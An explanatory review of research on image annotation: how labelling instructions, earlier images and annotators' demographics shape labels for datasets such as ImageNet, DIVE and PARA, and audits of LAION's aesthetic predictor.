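In *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022) chose a task that has a correct answer, unlike labelling faces or hateful posts. Their annotators outlined surgical instruments in frames from videos of keyhole surgery, and the researchers compared the results with high-quality reference outlines.

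The annotators were 156 professionals from four labelling companies and 708 MTurk workers. Each received one of three sets of slides. The first had 168 words of basic text. The second had 446 words and added counterexamples and uncommon cases, such as writing superimposed on the video. The third had the same text as the second, plus pictures.

The annotators worked on 14,040 images in total, but these came from only 234 different frames. Four people annotated each frame for every combination of the three sets of instructions and the five providers (the four companies and MTurk).

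The researchers scored each outline with the Dice coefficient:

Dice = 2 × area of overlap / (area of the annotator's outline + area of the reference outline)

A perfect match scores 1. A score of 0 means no overlap and counted as a severe error. The longer text made no significant difference to severe errors or the accuracy of the outlines. With the illustrated instructions, the odds of a severe error were 0.37 times those with the basic text (credible interval 0.28 to 0.50). The illustrations mainly helped annotators find the instruments, especially in difficult images, and did not significantly improve the outlines of instruments they had found.

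In a separate survey of 298 professional annotators, most had expected comprehensive written instructions to improve their work. Pictures seem better than words at showing which unusual cases count. LAION's volunteers disagreed about such cases when they labelled watermarks.

The experiment does not fully separate the effect of pictures from the effect of text. The illustrated slides contained 961 words, more than twice as many as the longer text-only version, and covered additional rare cases. Rädsch and colleagues also tested the instructions in a fixed order, with new annotators and a break of at least ten days each time, so other conditions could have changed between tests. They used a single dataset, and the company that sponsored the annotations had employed the lead researcher.

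The choice of annotators mattered more than the pictures. Under the same conditions, a professional's odds of a severe error were 0.09 times those of an MTurk worker. Professionals also gained more from the pictures. Compared with the longer text, the illustrated instructions cut severe errors by a median of 34 per cent at the companies and 14 per cent on MTurk. A developer who tests instructions on one annotator pool can't assume they will work equally well on another.

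### Rules, standards and pay

Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, borrowed a distinction from law. A rule against driving faster than 55 miles an hour leaves little to interpret, whereas a standard against driving at "excessive speed" leaves the driver to decide what is excessive. They asked 307 people to say whether each of 100 building entrances was barrier-free for a person in a wheelchair, and randomly assigned them to one of three instructions:

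- The full rules allowed no steps but accepted a doorstep of up to 2 centimetres, and required ramps to have a handrail.
- The incomplete rules accepted a "small" doorstep if it was technically necessary, and required ramps to be safe and easy to use.
- The standard required an entrance to be "accessible for wheelchair users without help by another person".

Annotators gave the correct label for 85.6 per cent of images under the full rules, 76.8 per cent under the incomplete rules and 74.9 per cent under the standard. Half of the participants could earn a £3 bonus on top of their £4.50 base payment if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were correct. The bonus had little effect overall, with 80.1 per cent correct among those who could earn it and 78.2 per cent among the rest. The difference was significant only under the full rules, where accuracy with the bonus reached 86.7 per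 cent.

How strongly the result for rules supports precise instructions depends on what "correct" means. One of the researchers had labelled the images in advance by following the full rules. Suppose an entrance has a gentle ramp with no handrail. An annotator who applies the standard might sensibly decide that a wheelchair user could get in without help, but the researchers would count this as an error.

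The incomplete rules, which lacked the handrail requirement and the 2-centimetre limit, were barely better than the standard. This suggests that much of the gain came from telling people about these two conventions, although the precise wording may also have made them more careful. To find out which instructions best identify accessible entrances, the researchers would have needed wheelchair users to try the doors.

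The small effect of pay fits this explanation. A bonus may encourage annotators to look harder, but they can't learn from it that a ramp needs a handrail.

### What annotators saw earlier

Annotators usually label images in a long sequence, and the earlier images can influence how they label later ones, much as instructions do. In *How One Microtask Affects Another*, Newell and Ruths (2016) had MTurk workers write five labels of their own for each of ten images. In the first experiment, half the workers began with five pictures of food and the other half with five pictures of activities such as dance and sport. Everyone then labelled the same five pictures of meals from different cultures.

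To measure how far the labels shifted, the researchers used the total variational distance, the share of two distributions that does not overlap. It is 0 if two groups give the same answers equally often and 100 per cent if they never give the same answer. With thousands of possible words, estimating the distance directly from word counts can greatly exaggerate it. Newell and Ruths instead trained a program to guess from a worker's labels which pictures the worker had seen first, and used its accuracy to set a minimum:

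distance ≥ 2 × accuracy − 1

In the first experiment, the distance was at least 51.3 per cent, which means the program guessed correctly about 76 per cent of the time. In a second experiment, workers first saw either food or kitchen objects, and the distance was at least 30.6 per cent. The effect fell from 28.1 per cent on the first shared picture to 12.4 per cent on the fifth.

In the second experiment, workers who had just labelled pictures of food used the word "food" less often on the first shared picture and specific words such as "cheese" and "apple" more often, so the earlier pictures did more than make them think of food.

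By comparison, a slide naming a fictitious funder interested in food or in kitchen objects only slightly changed the words workers used. When workers had to read the purpose of the study and then pick it from a list, the distance rose to 36.1 per cent, about the same as the effect of the earlier pictures. A statement at the top of a task may have little effect unless annotators have to show that they have read it.

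These percentages come from free descriptions, so they do not show how much a safety label or a beauty score would change. Any such change would matter for the labelling loop behind DALL·E 2, in which annotators checked batches of images that a classifier had flagged. A swimsuit may look mild after a run of explicit pictures. Shuffling the images would prevent this from systematically affecting particular pictures, but a batch of mostly explicit images could still shift all the annotators' idea of what is normal.

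### ImageNet and the question of what an image contains

The makers of ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled images, searched the web for the name of each class and showed the results to MTurk workers, who marked the pictures that contained the object. The workers did not know what the other classes were. Such a narrow question can affect a whole field, because researchers have for years compared image classifiers on ImageNet-1k, the collection's best-known part, which has 1,000 classes.

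In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) compared asking annotators to judge one label at a time, as in the original ImageNet task, with asking them to choose among several. They took 10,000 ImageNet images and gathered about 14 possible labels for each, mostly from the guesses of ten classifiers. Annotators first judged each label on its own. New annotators then saw the most popular labels together and chose one for each object and one for the main object.

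When annotators judged each label separately, they accepted another label at least as often as the ImageNet label for nearly 40 per cent of the images. Even when an image appeared to show a single object, they often accepted several labels that could not all be right. When they had to choose between labels, they selected far fewer.

More than a fifth of the images contained objects from at least two classes. In 650 of these 2,156 images, most annotators thought the main object was something other than the ImageNet label. One image was labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked helmet, but annotators thought the military uniform was more prominent. Classifiers still tended to predict the ImageNet label for such images, so they had probably learned patterns in how ImageNet was labelled as well as how to recognise objects.

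The comparison makes the original question look somewhat worse than it was, because classifiers had suggested many of the alternative labels, and annotators therefore faced plausible mistakes that a web search might not have produced. But it still shows why asking people to confirm a label is a weak check. If a search for one dog breed returns a photo of a similar breed, an annotator who has seen only the first breed's name will probably confirm it. The search results then determine the label, much as searches of CLIP embeddings determined many of the labels for LAION's safety classifier.

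A written definition doesn't always help. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) describes the class "tiger cat", which ImageNet takes from a dictionary-like database that defines it as "a cat having a striped coat". Many cats fit both this definition and that of another class, "tabby", which covers grey or tawny cats mottled with black. The "tiger cat" class also contains wild cats and even tigers. Kisel and colleagues ran a version of CLIP on the class's training images, and it classified 57.2 per cent of them as tabbies, 23.8 per cent as tigers and only 6.9 per cent as tiger cats. The model also makes mistakes, but the researchers trust its figure for tigers as an estimate of their share of the class.

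### Relabelling and copying ImageNet

Later researchers again changed what they asked annotators to do. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) attributes some of the systematic errors to the rule that each image gets one label, and introduces new labels that allow for several objects. For *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), trained annotators marked every object from ImageNet's classes in images from 625 of those classes. They gave more than one label to about 40 per cent of the images, nearly twice the share that Tsipras and colleagues had found, and no label to about 5 per cent. Some of the difference may come from the choice of classes, but annotators who search for every object will also find more than people who pick from a short list.

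These corrections often disagree. Kisel and colleagues compared several relabelling studies of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which researchers use for testing. They found that 57.2 per cent of the images had been reviewed in more than one study. The studies gave identical labels to 33 per cent of the whole set, or about 58 per cent of the images they had in common. Kisel and colleagues attribute the disagreements to the studies' different methods, which led annotators to interpret the classes differently.

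Copying the original procedure is also difficult. ImageNet-v2 is a later test set built to match the original ImageNet on selection frequency, the share of annotators who say that an image contains the object. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) points out that a limited number of annotators can give only an estimate of this share, and that matching on the estimate biases the copy.

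An example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose every image is either clear, so that 90 per cent of all annotators would select it, or doubtful, so that 50 per cent would. Ten people judge each image, and the researchers match images that got seven votes. A clear image gets exactly seven votes about 5.7 per cent of the time, and a doubtful one 11.7 per cent of the time. If 90 per cent of the old images are clear but only 30 per cent of the new candidates are, the chance that an image with seven votes is clear is:

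Old images: (0.9 × 0.057) / (0.9 × 0.057 + 0.1 × 0.117) ≈ 0.81

New images: (0.3 × 0.057) / (0.3 × 0.057 + 0.7 × 0.117) ≈ 0.17

All these images have a measured selection frequency of 70 per cent. With unlimited annotators, the old images would average about 83 per cent and the new ones about 57 per cent. The new dataset would therefore contain more doubtful images than the old one, and classifiers would seem to get worse only because the test was harder. The same problem can arise whenever a developer matches a new dataset to an old one using scores from a few people.

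In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), the most recent attempt at relabelling, annotators studied the images in each group of classes and revised the class definitions before labelling. The researchers also revised the guidelines repeatedly, because the annotators kept finding difficult cases. Changing the instructions during the work probably produces better labels, but images labelled early may reflect an older definition unless someone rechecks them. The researchers also found that errors in ImageNet-1k had spread directly into other test sets based on it.

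### Do clearer instructions remove bias?

The experiments partly support the case for better instructions, since detailed guidelines, full rules and illustrated slides all improved the labels by the researchers' own measures. But agreement between annotators measures consistency, and consistent labels can still be biased.

Suppose 20 per cent of the public thinks photographs of breastfeeding are unsafe, and a developer asks annotators to judge one. With vague instructions, 50 per cent of annotators flag the picture as unsafe, so two annotators agree half of the time. The developer then adds a rule that any exposed breast is unsafe. Now 95 per cent flag the picture, and two annotators agree about 90 per cent of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). The labels match the written policy much more closely, but the gap between the share of annotators who flag the picture and the share of the public who think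 it unsafe has grown from 30 percentage points to 75.

The higher agreement is useful to developers who only want to enforce their own policy. The case for strict instructions is much weaker for aesthetic scores, because a detailed guide to beauty would replace the annotators' taste with its author's. Example pictures could have the same effect.

Röttger and colleagues write that even guidelines for applying a policy inevitably have gaps, where annotators must use their own judgement, and that implicit biases can persist despite explicit guidance. They cite earlier work in which instructions aimed at racial bias in hate-speech labels reduced the bias but did not definitively eliminate it. They recommend a diverse group of annotators even when the aim is to apply a single view.

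Written guidelines let people outside the project see which view was chosen and object to it, but only if developers publish them. Rädsch and colleagues found that 76 per cent of recent competitions in medical image analysis did not report any labelling instructions, even though organisers are asked to supply them.

Publishing the guidelines still does not show which ones an annotator applied to a particular image. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) observes that annotators usually record only the final label, and proposes that they also record which guidelines they applied. For example, if annotators recorded that they had marked a nude painting as unsafe under a rule on nudity, a developer who later added an exception for art could find the affected labels without relabelling the whole collection.

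## Studies that compare groups of annotators

Even with good labelling instructions, a developer has to choose the annotators. To find out how much that choice matters, researchers show the same images to people of different ages, sexes, ethnicities or levels of education and compare their labels.

### A dataset built around disagreement

Rastogi and colleagues designed DIVE, a dataset of safety ratings, to compare groups of annotators. They took 1,000 prompt-image pairs from Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge in which people tried to get image generators to produce unsafe pictures from harmless-looking prompts. Of these pairs, 450 concerned bias (such as stereotypes), 300 were sexually explicit and 250 were violent.

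The person who submitted each pair had called it unsafe, and five policy-trained annotators had then judged it. Rastogi and colleagues prioritised pairs whose six votes were most evenly split. Pairs with two to four "unsafe" votes made up 17 per cent of the challenge's data but 53 per cent of DIVE. Pairs that all six people had called unsafe made up 44 per cent of the challenge's data and 5.5 per cent of DIVE.

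The new annotators were 637 people from Prolific, in 30 groups of similar size. There was one group for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities; one group, for example, was Black women aged 18 to 27. Each person judged about 50 pairs, and each pair received about 32 judgements. Annotators rated how harmful or offensive they found the image, and how harmful other people would find it, on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "completely". Agreement beyond chance was only 0.24.

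### How far apart the groups are

The table shows the average scores, where 0 means not at all harmful and 4 means completely harmful.

| Annotators | Harm to self | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| White | 0.77 | 1.15 |
| Latinx | 0.90 | 1.32 |
| East Asian | 0.91 | 1.24 |
| South Asian | 1.04 | 1.36 |
| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 |
| Aged 44 or over | 0.96 | 1.27 |
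| Aged 28 to 43 | 0.96 | 1.30 |
| Aged 18 to 27 | 0.97 | 1.28 |

Rastogi and colleagues also express the gaps as probabilities, where 0.5 means no difference. When a Black and a White annotator judge images on the same topic, the probability that the Black annotator gives the higher score for harm to self is 0.57. This kind of statistic normally counts a tie as half a win for each side, so if half of all comparisons were ties, the Black annotator would give the higher score in 32 comparisons out of 100 and the White annotator in 18. The probability that a woman gives a higher score than a man is 0.55. For the youngest annotators compared with the oldest, it is only 0.503.

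The gaps for ethnicity and gender are probably not due to a few unusual annotators. There were about 127 annotators in each ethnic group. If annotators' average scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the standard error of a gap between two ethnic groups is about 0.10 points. The gap between Black and White annotators was 0.43 points.

The gaps were narrower when annotators judged harm to others. The probability fell from 0.57 to 0.53 for Black and White annotators, and from 0.55 to 0.52 for women and men. A developer could therefore make labels depend less on who the annotators are by asking about other people, but annotators would then be guessing. On average, they guessed a harm of 1.28 for others and reported 0.96 for themselves. Annotators were asked how harmful "any other people" would find the image, and some may have pictured the most easily offended person.

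The many images that sexualised women do not seem to be the main reason women gave higher scores. *Just a strange pic* uses the same ratings and finds that the difference between women's and men's scores barely changes when the 350 pairs that were sexual or concerned gender are removed. Removing 200 pairs about race or nationality also made almost no difference to the gap between White annotators and everyone else. The groups seem to differ in how they judge harm generally, not only when the images show people like themselves.

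### Agreement within and between groups

Average scores show whether a group is stricter than others, but not whether its members object to the same images. Rastogi and colleagues measured this with the group association index, which divides agreement within a group by the group's agreement with everyone else.

The index was 1.04 for women as a whole, so women agreed with one another only slightly more than with men. It was 1.12 for Black annotators as a whole. Black annotators aged 18 to 27 had an agreement of 0.33 with one another and 0.24 with everyone else, for an index of 1.38. The index was 1.29 for Black annotators aged 28 to 43 and 1.06 for those aged 44 or over. Of these results, only those for Black annotators as a whole and for the two younger Black groups remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

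Comparing age groups alone would have hidden this pattern, because the index for all annotators aged 18 to 27 was only 1.04. Two other combined groups, East Asian annotators aged 44 or over and Latinx annotators aged 44 or over, each had an index of 0.83, meaning that their members agreed slightly more with outsiders than with one another.

Even so, young Black annotators disagreed a lot among themselves. Their agreement of 0.33 is high for this dataset but far too low for any one of them to represent the rest.

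### Panels of five

Developers often collect only three to five judgements per image. To test how a panel's membership might affect the result, Rastogi and colleagues formed two panels for each pair by drawing five answers from one group and five from all the other annotators. A panel flagged the pair as unsafe if its average score passed a threshold. The researchers repeated this 100 times and counted the pairs on which the two panels disagreed in the same direction at least half of the time.

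Of the 450 bias pairs, South Asian, Latinx and Black panels each flagged between 24 and 28 that panels of other annotators passed. White panels passed 17 pairs that panels of non-White annotators flagged. In each of the three categories, panels of women flagged between 9 and 14 pairs that panels of men passed. They also flagged most of the pairs that panels of men flagged.

These numbers are small, at most about 6 per cent of the bias pairs, but the counting rule is strict. If the panels' verdicts are independent, a pair that one panel calls "unsafe" 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent of the time just misses the count, because the chance that only the first panel calls it unsafe is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

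The figures for ethnic groups may also be too high. Each pair received about 32 answers, or roughly six from each ethnicity, so the 100 "random" panels of Black annotators for a given pair had nearly the same members. If those six happened to be strict, the simulation would count their strictness as a difference between groups. Repeating the simulation with the ethnic labels shuffled among annotators would show how many pairs appear to differ between groups by chance. The figures for women and men are less vulnerable to this problem, because about 16 people of each gender judged every pair.

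### Trained annotators and safety classifiers

Policy-trained annotators called 24 per cent of DIVE's pairs unsafe by majority vote. Rastogi and colleagues also ran two automatic safety classifiers, ShieldGemma, which flagged 25 per cent of the pairs, and LlavaGuard, which flagged 34 per cent. The trained annotators and both classifiers all passed 307 of the 450 bias pairs (68 per cent), 38 per cent of the explicit pairs and 35 per cent of the violent ones.

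For each pair, the researchers then took the higher of each person's two harm scores and used the most common score among the 637 annotators as the reference. By this standard, the trained annotators and both classifiers missed many of the harmful bias pairs. The trained annotators and LlavaGuard did better on explicit and violent images, and ShieldGemma did better only on explicit ones.

An earlier paper on the same ratings, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024), *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*, reports that overall, 25 per cent of images were judged safe by most trained annotators but unsafe by the diverse pool. In a similar study of chatbot conversations, the trained annotators were stricter. The researchers do not explain the reversal, but they note that pictures can be more ambiguous than text. A written reference to an Asian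 man is clear, but viewers may disagree about whether a generated picture shows one.

Part of the gap comes from how the researchers chose the pairs. In the full Adversarial Nibbler data, a majority of the trained annotators called about 53 per cent of pairs unsafe. In DIVE, the figure is 24 per cent, because the researchers favoured pairs on which the annotators were split or disagreed with the submitter. In more than a third of DIVE's pairs, none of the five trained annotators had called the pair unsafe. Trained annotators will therefore look more lenient on these images than they usually are. The researchers did not use the two classifiers to select the pairs, so the classifiers' misses on bias are somewhat better evidence of a blind spot.

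A trained annotator who passes a stereotyped picture may also be applying the policy correctly. If the policy doesn't cover a picture in which every criminal is Black, the policy is at fault, and hiring more diverse people to apply it would not help. Rastogi and colleagues cannot separate the effects of training and background because they do not know the trained annotators' ages, genders or ethnicities.

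### What annotators wrote

Annotators could explain their ratings in comments, and they left 5,372. A third of the annotators wrote none, while 90 wrote more than 20 each, so the comments represent some annotators much better than others.

Many comments in *Just a strange pic* concern things the instructions didn't cover. Annotators were disturbed by distorted faces and misplaced limbs, which developers usually treat as quality problems rather than safety problems. One read a distorted face as a sign of pain. Others judged the prompt as well as the picture. For the prompt "Red paint over man sleeping", 28 annotators marked the result as violent and four marked it as not harmful. Some relied on the prompt and accepted that the red was paint, while others thought that anyone who saw the picture without the prompt would take it for blood. Nudity also tended to draw attention away from other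 concerns, so annotators might label an image that was both sexual and stereotyped only as sexual.

For one image, the difference between groups was the reverse of the difference in their average scores. The prompt used a racial slur against Black people, and every non-Black annotator called the resulting image unsafe, while every Black annotator called it safe. If a developer added a fixed amount to White annotators' scores to match Black annotators' average, the label for this image would get worse.

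The researchers also used a language model to detect moral language, which it found in 24.4 per cent of the comments and 7.0 per cent of the prompts. Comments about equality, purity (which covers disgust and sexual decency) or protecting people from harm tended to accompany higher harm scores. The model was not very reliable. On posts that people had already labelled, its F1 score was 0.54 for protecting people from harm and only 0.24 for purity.

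According to the paper's abstract, guidelines influence which images annotators flag, but the study could not test this because everyone received the same instructions. Those instructions also told annotators to draw on their "unique values" and personal experiences, so it is unsurprising that they went beyond the listed types of harm. The comments show what people consider when a developer invites their views, but not how much of this they would still consider under a detailed policy.

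### Judging faces

In *Uncovering labeler bias in machine learning annotation tasks*, Haliburton, Leusmann and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to judge strangers' incomes from photographs, which they could only do by guessing. The photographs came from 56 people, four of each sex from each of seven ethnic groups, who reported their own sex and ethnicity. The annotators were another 98 people, balanced by sex and ethnicity in the same way. Each annotator saw 14 of the faces, rated each person's income on a slider from "low" to "high", and answered questions about traits such as competence and social status.

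The table gives effect sizes as partial eta squared, which is the share of the variation that a factor accounts for after excluding variation due to the other factors.

| Factor | Income | Competence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator's ethnicity | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Annotator's sex | 0.02 (not significant) | 0.04 | 0.01 (not significant) |
| Ethnicity of the person pictured | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
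| Sex of the person pictured | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

The reported values overstate the effects of the annotator's ethnicity, because with seven groups and only 98 people, chance alone would produce an average value of about 0.07. A standard correction reduces the 0.14 for income to about 0.08. The figures for annotators and faces are also not directly comparable, because the analysis measures annotator effects against differences between people and face effects against differences within each person's ratings.

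Annotators of different ethnicities used different parts of the income scale, but they did not clearly disagree about which ethnic groups looked richer. A test for such disagreement was not significant (p = 0.21), although 14 annotators per ethnicity may be too few to detect it. If the pattern is real, changing the annotators would affect labels with a fixed cut-off more than rankings of faces. It would do little to correct for stereotypes that all the groups appear to share. Haliburton and colleagues therefore warn that a diverse pool of annotators will still produce biased labels of faces.

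In a second experiment, 210 MTurk workers drew boxes around vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians in ten street scenes. Accuracy varied with the worker's ethnicity (effect sizes of 0.08 and 0.11 on two measures) but not significantly with sex. Ethnicity may be a proxy for differences in country, equipment or experience with such tasks, since it is unlikely in itself to affect how well someone draws a box around a car. Haliburton and colleagues caution against concluding that any group is better at labelling in general.

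### Describing people at work

Annotators can also differ in the words they choose. Otterbacher (2018), in *Social Cues, Social Biases*, had MTurk workers describe stock photographs of smiling bartenders, firefighters and police officers. The photographs showed a Black woman, a Black man, a White woman and a White man in each job. The analysis covered about 1,260 descriptions by White native English speakers in the United States, so it compares annotators by gender but not by ethnicity.

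Otterbacher was looking for a pattern known from social psychology, in which people tend to describe someone who fits their expectations in general, interpretive terms ("friendly", "professional") and someone who doesn't in concrete ones ("holding a hose"). If annotators call White men "engineers" but describe the clothes of other people in the same job, a classifier trained on these descriptions may be worse at recognising those other people as engineers.

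Half of the workers saw the picture alone. Their use of subjective words differed significantly only for bartenders, with more such words for White bartenders than for Black bartenders. The other workers also saw three "popular tags", "smile", "strong" and "clever", which were the same for every picture. Otterbacher had chosen these tags, although workers would have assumed they came from other people.

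In their tags, women used more subjective words than men for all three jobs. Both sexes used more subjective words for male bartenders and firefighters than for female ones. White men used more of these words for pictures of White men than for pictures of anyone else, but White women did not do the same for pictures of White women.

Annotators' gender therefore clearly affected their use of subjective wording under only one version of the task. Comparing groups under a single set of instructions can miss a gap that appears under another. However, most of these effects were small, and the study used only one photograph for each combination of job, race and sex. Some of the differences between the people pictured could be due to a warmer smile or better lighting in one photograph.

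### Ratings of beauty

Unlike Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, two newer datasets of aesthetic ratings, PARA and LAPIS, record who the annotators were. *Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment with Rich Attributes* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduced PARA, for which 438 people rated 31,220 photographs from 1 to 5. Each photograph received about 25 ratings, and the dataset includes every annotator's age, gender, education, personality traits and experience with art and photography. LAPIS contains ratings of 11,723 artworks.

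Yang and colleagues found that annotators agreed most about the photographs with the highest scores and less about those with the lowest. Averages close to 1 and averages close to 5 both leave little room for disagreement, so the limits of the scale may not explain the difference. People may agree more about what is beautiful than about what is ugly.

*On the Role of Individual Differences in Current Approaches to Computational Image Aesthetics* (Chen, Strafforello and colleagues, 2025) divides the annotators of PARA, a dataset of photographs, and LAPIS, a dataset of artworks, by one trait at a time and measures how well each division separates their scores. Education separates the scores best in both datasets, followed by experience with photography in PARA and experience with art in LAPIS. When models are trained on some groups and tested on others, the errors also vary most with education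 and experience.

These results rank the traits by importance but do not show that any of them predicts taste well. Education may partly reflect other differences, such as age or income. The ranking is still useful to developers, who often balance a pool of annotators by age and gender. A pool with equal numbers of men and women could consist almost entirely of graduates or keen photographers, as on a photography contest site.

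Chen and colleagues found further evidence that averaged labels contain information about the people who gave them. They trained one version of their model on averages from random subsets of each picture's annotators, along with the annotators' traits, instead of always using the average of everyone. Its predictions of the overall average hardly changed, but its predictions for individual people it had not been trained on improved by 20.9 per cent.

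Culture is harder to study with these data because PARA does not record nationality, and the 578 annotators in LAPIS come from 44 countries, an average of about 13 per country.

### Models in place of annotators

A vision-language model that scores images in place of annotators may match some people's taste better than others'. In *AesBiasBench*, Li, Po and colleagues (2025) had 19 models rate the photographs in PARA as negative, normal or positive, and compared the models' ratings with those from each group of annotators. For overall visual appeal, 17 models matched women better than men, 17 matched people aged 22 to 25 better than any other age group, and 17 matched university-educated people best.

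Li and colleagues' counts show which group each model matched best, but not by how much. The number of annotators in each group could also affect the outcome, because a larger group's average contains less random error, so almost any sensible model will match it better. The 19 models are not independent, since several are different sizes of the same model. The results do not show how much the human groups differed from one another.

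Another option is to tell a model whose views to represent. Rastogi and colleagues gave a small version of Google's Gemma the safety task and a profile, such as that of a woman of a certain age and ethnicity, and compared its scores with those of real annotators in that group. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two sets of scores put the images in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The average tau was 0.23 with a profile and 0.02 without one. Adding examples of scored prompts did not help.

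A correlation of 0.23 is too weak for the model to replace annotators, and the profile may not have caused the improvement. Only the prompts with profiles included an explanation that 0 meant safe and 4 meant very unsafe, so the model may have misunderstood the scale in the other prompts. Testing it with the same explanation but no profile, or with the wrong profile, would show whether it had learned anything about the groups.

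Li and colleagues found that stating a person's identity could make a model's answers less accurate. When asked which emotion a photograph would evoke, 17 of the models matched women's answers best if the prompt gave no identity, but 17 matched men's best if it gave one. For Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, similarity to women's real answers fell by 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the prompt stated the person's gender. Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted fear more often for women, younger people and people with less education. A developer who uses such a model to replace missing annotators may add stereotypes about those annotators to the labels.

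### How much demographics explain

Critics of demographic comparisons object that most disagreement is between individuals, so an annotator's age, gender or ethnicity is a poor predictor of how that person will label an image. DIVE's figures support this. When Rastogi and colleagues divided annotators by a single trait, such as gender, those who shared it agreed with each other only slightly more than with outsiders. Agreement ranged from 0.23 to 0.27 within groups and from 0.23 to 0.25 with outsiders.

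The largest gap in DIVE's individual scores is also small compared with the spread of opinion. If scores followed a bell curve, a probability of 0.57 would correspond to a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Between two groups of equal size, that gap would account for about 1.5 per cent of the variation in scores, slightly more than the annotator's country explained in the study by Parrish and colleagues.

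Some of the remaining variation comes from careless or inconsistent answers rather than personal views. Wong and colleagues' normalised measure helps to remove that effect. It equals 1 when two pools differ no more than their own inconsistency would predict. In DIVE, it is about 0.98 for women compared with men. For Black annotators aged 18 to 27 compared with everyone else, it is about 0.84, assuming the others agreed among themselves as much as the whole pool did. Most groups therefore seem to have judged the images in much the same way on average, with at least one real exception.

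A trait that hardly predicts one person's answer can largely determine the average of many people's answers, because averaging cancels out individual differences and leaves the difference a group shares. The table shows how often a panel of Black annotators would give an image a higher average score than a panel of White annotators of the same size, assuming that the gap between the two groups is the same for every image and that scores follow a bell curve.

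| Annotators in each panel | Black panel gives the higher average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 57% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 25 | 81% |
| 100 | 96% |

The objection therefore holds for a developer who wants to predict a particular annotator's answer, but it is much weaker for one who averages many answers from a lopsided pool. In DIVE, the average score for harm to self was 1.20 among Black annotators and 0.77 among White annotators. A rule that removed images scoring above 1.0 would remove a typical image if all the annotators were Black and keep it if they were all White. This example is simplified, because the gap varies between images and can reverse, as it did for the racial slur.

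Gaps between countries can be larger, as Wong and colleagues found when raters in Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur judged which faces showed contentment. DIVE could not have found such a gap, because all its annotators lived in the United States or the United Kingdom.

DIVE's choice of images probably enlarges the gaps between groups. Almost everybody will call a picture of a massacre harmful and a picture of a teapot harmless, so groups can differ much only on images between these extremes. If two groups differed by 0.4 points on contested images and 0.1 points on the rest, the average gap would be 0.15 points with 17 per cent contested images, as in the challenge's data, and 0.26 points with DIVE's 53 per cent. An ordinary web collection would contain far fewer contested images than either, so its average gap would be smaller. But the selection also increases disagreement between individuals,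 so it does not explain why the groups account for so little of the total disagreement.

The annotators were not representative of the public either, because the researchers used Prolific to recruit only people who spoke fluent English, had attended at least a technical or community college and had agreed to see harmful content. People who find such images most upsetting probably declined. Some categories were very broad. "East Asian" included people from the Middle East, and "South Asian" included people from Southeast Asia.

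Each ethnicity made up about a fifth of DIVE's annotator pool, so the overall average does not represent any real country. The average score for harm to self was 0.96, but the same group averages would give 0.87 in a population that was 60 per cent White and 10 per cent from each of the other four groups. Even 0.87 would be accurate only if people who volunteer to rate disturbing pictures for money judge them as people who don't volunteer would.

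## Audits of trained image classifiers

Disagreements between groups of annotators affect an image generator only if they carry over into a trained classifier's scores. Auditors can check this without the developer's cooperation or any record of who labelled what. They have tested classifiers on collections of existing images, generated images that differ mainly in the person's race or gender, and edited versions of a single photograph.

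### Which captions pass the cut-off

Taylor and colleagues audited LAION's aesthetic predictor using the LAION-Aesthetics dataset, which contains about 1.2 billion images with English captions and scores of at least 4.5. About 625,000 of these images scored 6.5 or more, and researchers often fine-tune generators on this subset. To find out what kinds of images score this high, Taylor and colleagues compared the subset's captions with those of the whole dataset.

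Their measure was pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word appears in the subset with how often it would appear there by chance:

PMI = log (share of high-scoring captions with the word / share of all captions with the word)

PMI is zero if the word is equally common in the high-scoring subset and the whole dataset, positive if it is more common in the subset, and negative if it is less common. The word "white", for example, had a PMI of −0.95 and appeared in 9,617 of the high-scoring captions, or about 1.5 per cent. Taylor and colleagues do not state the base of their logarithms. If it was 2, "white" was 2^−0.95 ≈ 0.52 times as common in the subset as in the whole dataset, and the captions of a random sample of 625,000 images would have contained it about 18,600 times. With natural logarithms, the ratio would be 0.39.

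A PMI value does not show how many images are involved. "Latino" and its variants also had a PMI of −0.95, but they appeared in only 26 captions in the subset.

Captions that mentioned women passed the cut-off of 6.5 more often than expected by chance, and captions that mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people passed less often. "Woman" and "women" together had the highest PMI of all the identity terms and appeared in 15,706 high-scoring captions. "Gay" appeared in 102, "lesbian" in 20, "transgender" in 9 and "non-binary" in none. A count as small as 9 could easily have been 6 or 12 by chance. Captions that mentioned Hindus, Buddhists or Christians also passed more often than expected by chance, while those that mentioned Jews or Muslims passed less often.

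Captions don't reliably identify who is in a picture. Taylor and colleagues note that people seldom mention when a person is White, so the search misses most pictures of White people. It also matches white dresses and white backgrounds. "African" could come from a photograph of an African elephant, and "Buddhist" from one of a temple. The predictor tends to score nature and city scenes highly, so such captions could raise a word's PMI even when nobody is in the picture.

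Some of the difference may come from the mix of websites. The 25 most common sites supplied about 36 per cent of the whole dataset and 52 per cent of the high-scoring subset. Sites for independent artists and photographers, such as DeviantArt and 500px, were more prominent in the subset. If portrait photographers often write "woman" and clothing shops often write "men's T-shirt", "woman" would have the higher PMI even if the predictor gave equally good portraits of men and women the same score. Comparing captions from the same site would help test this. Whatever the cause, a developer who trains on the subset gets more captions about women than a random sample would contain.

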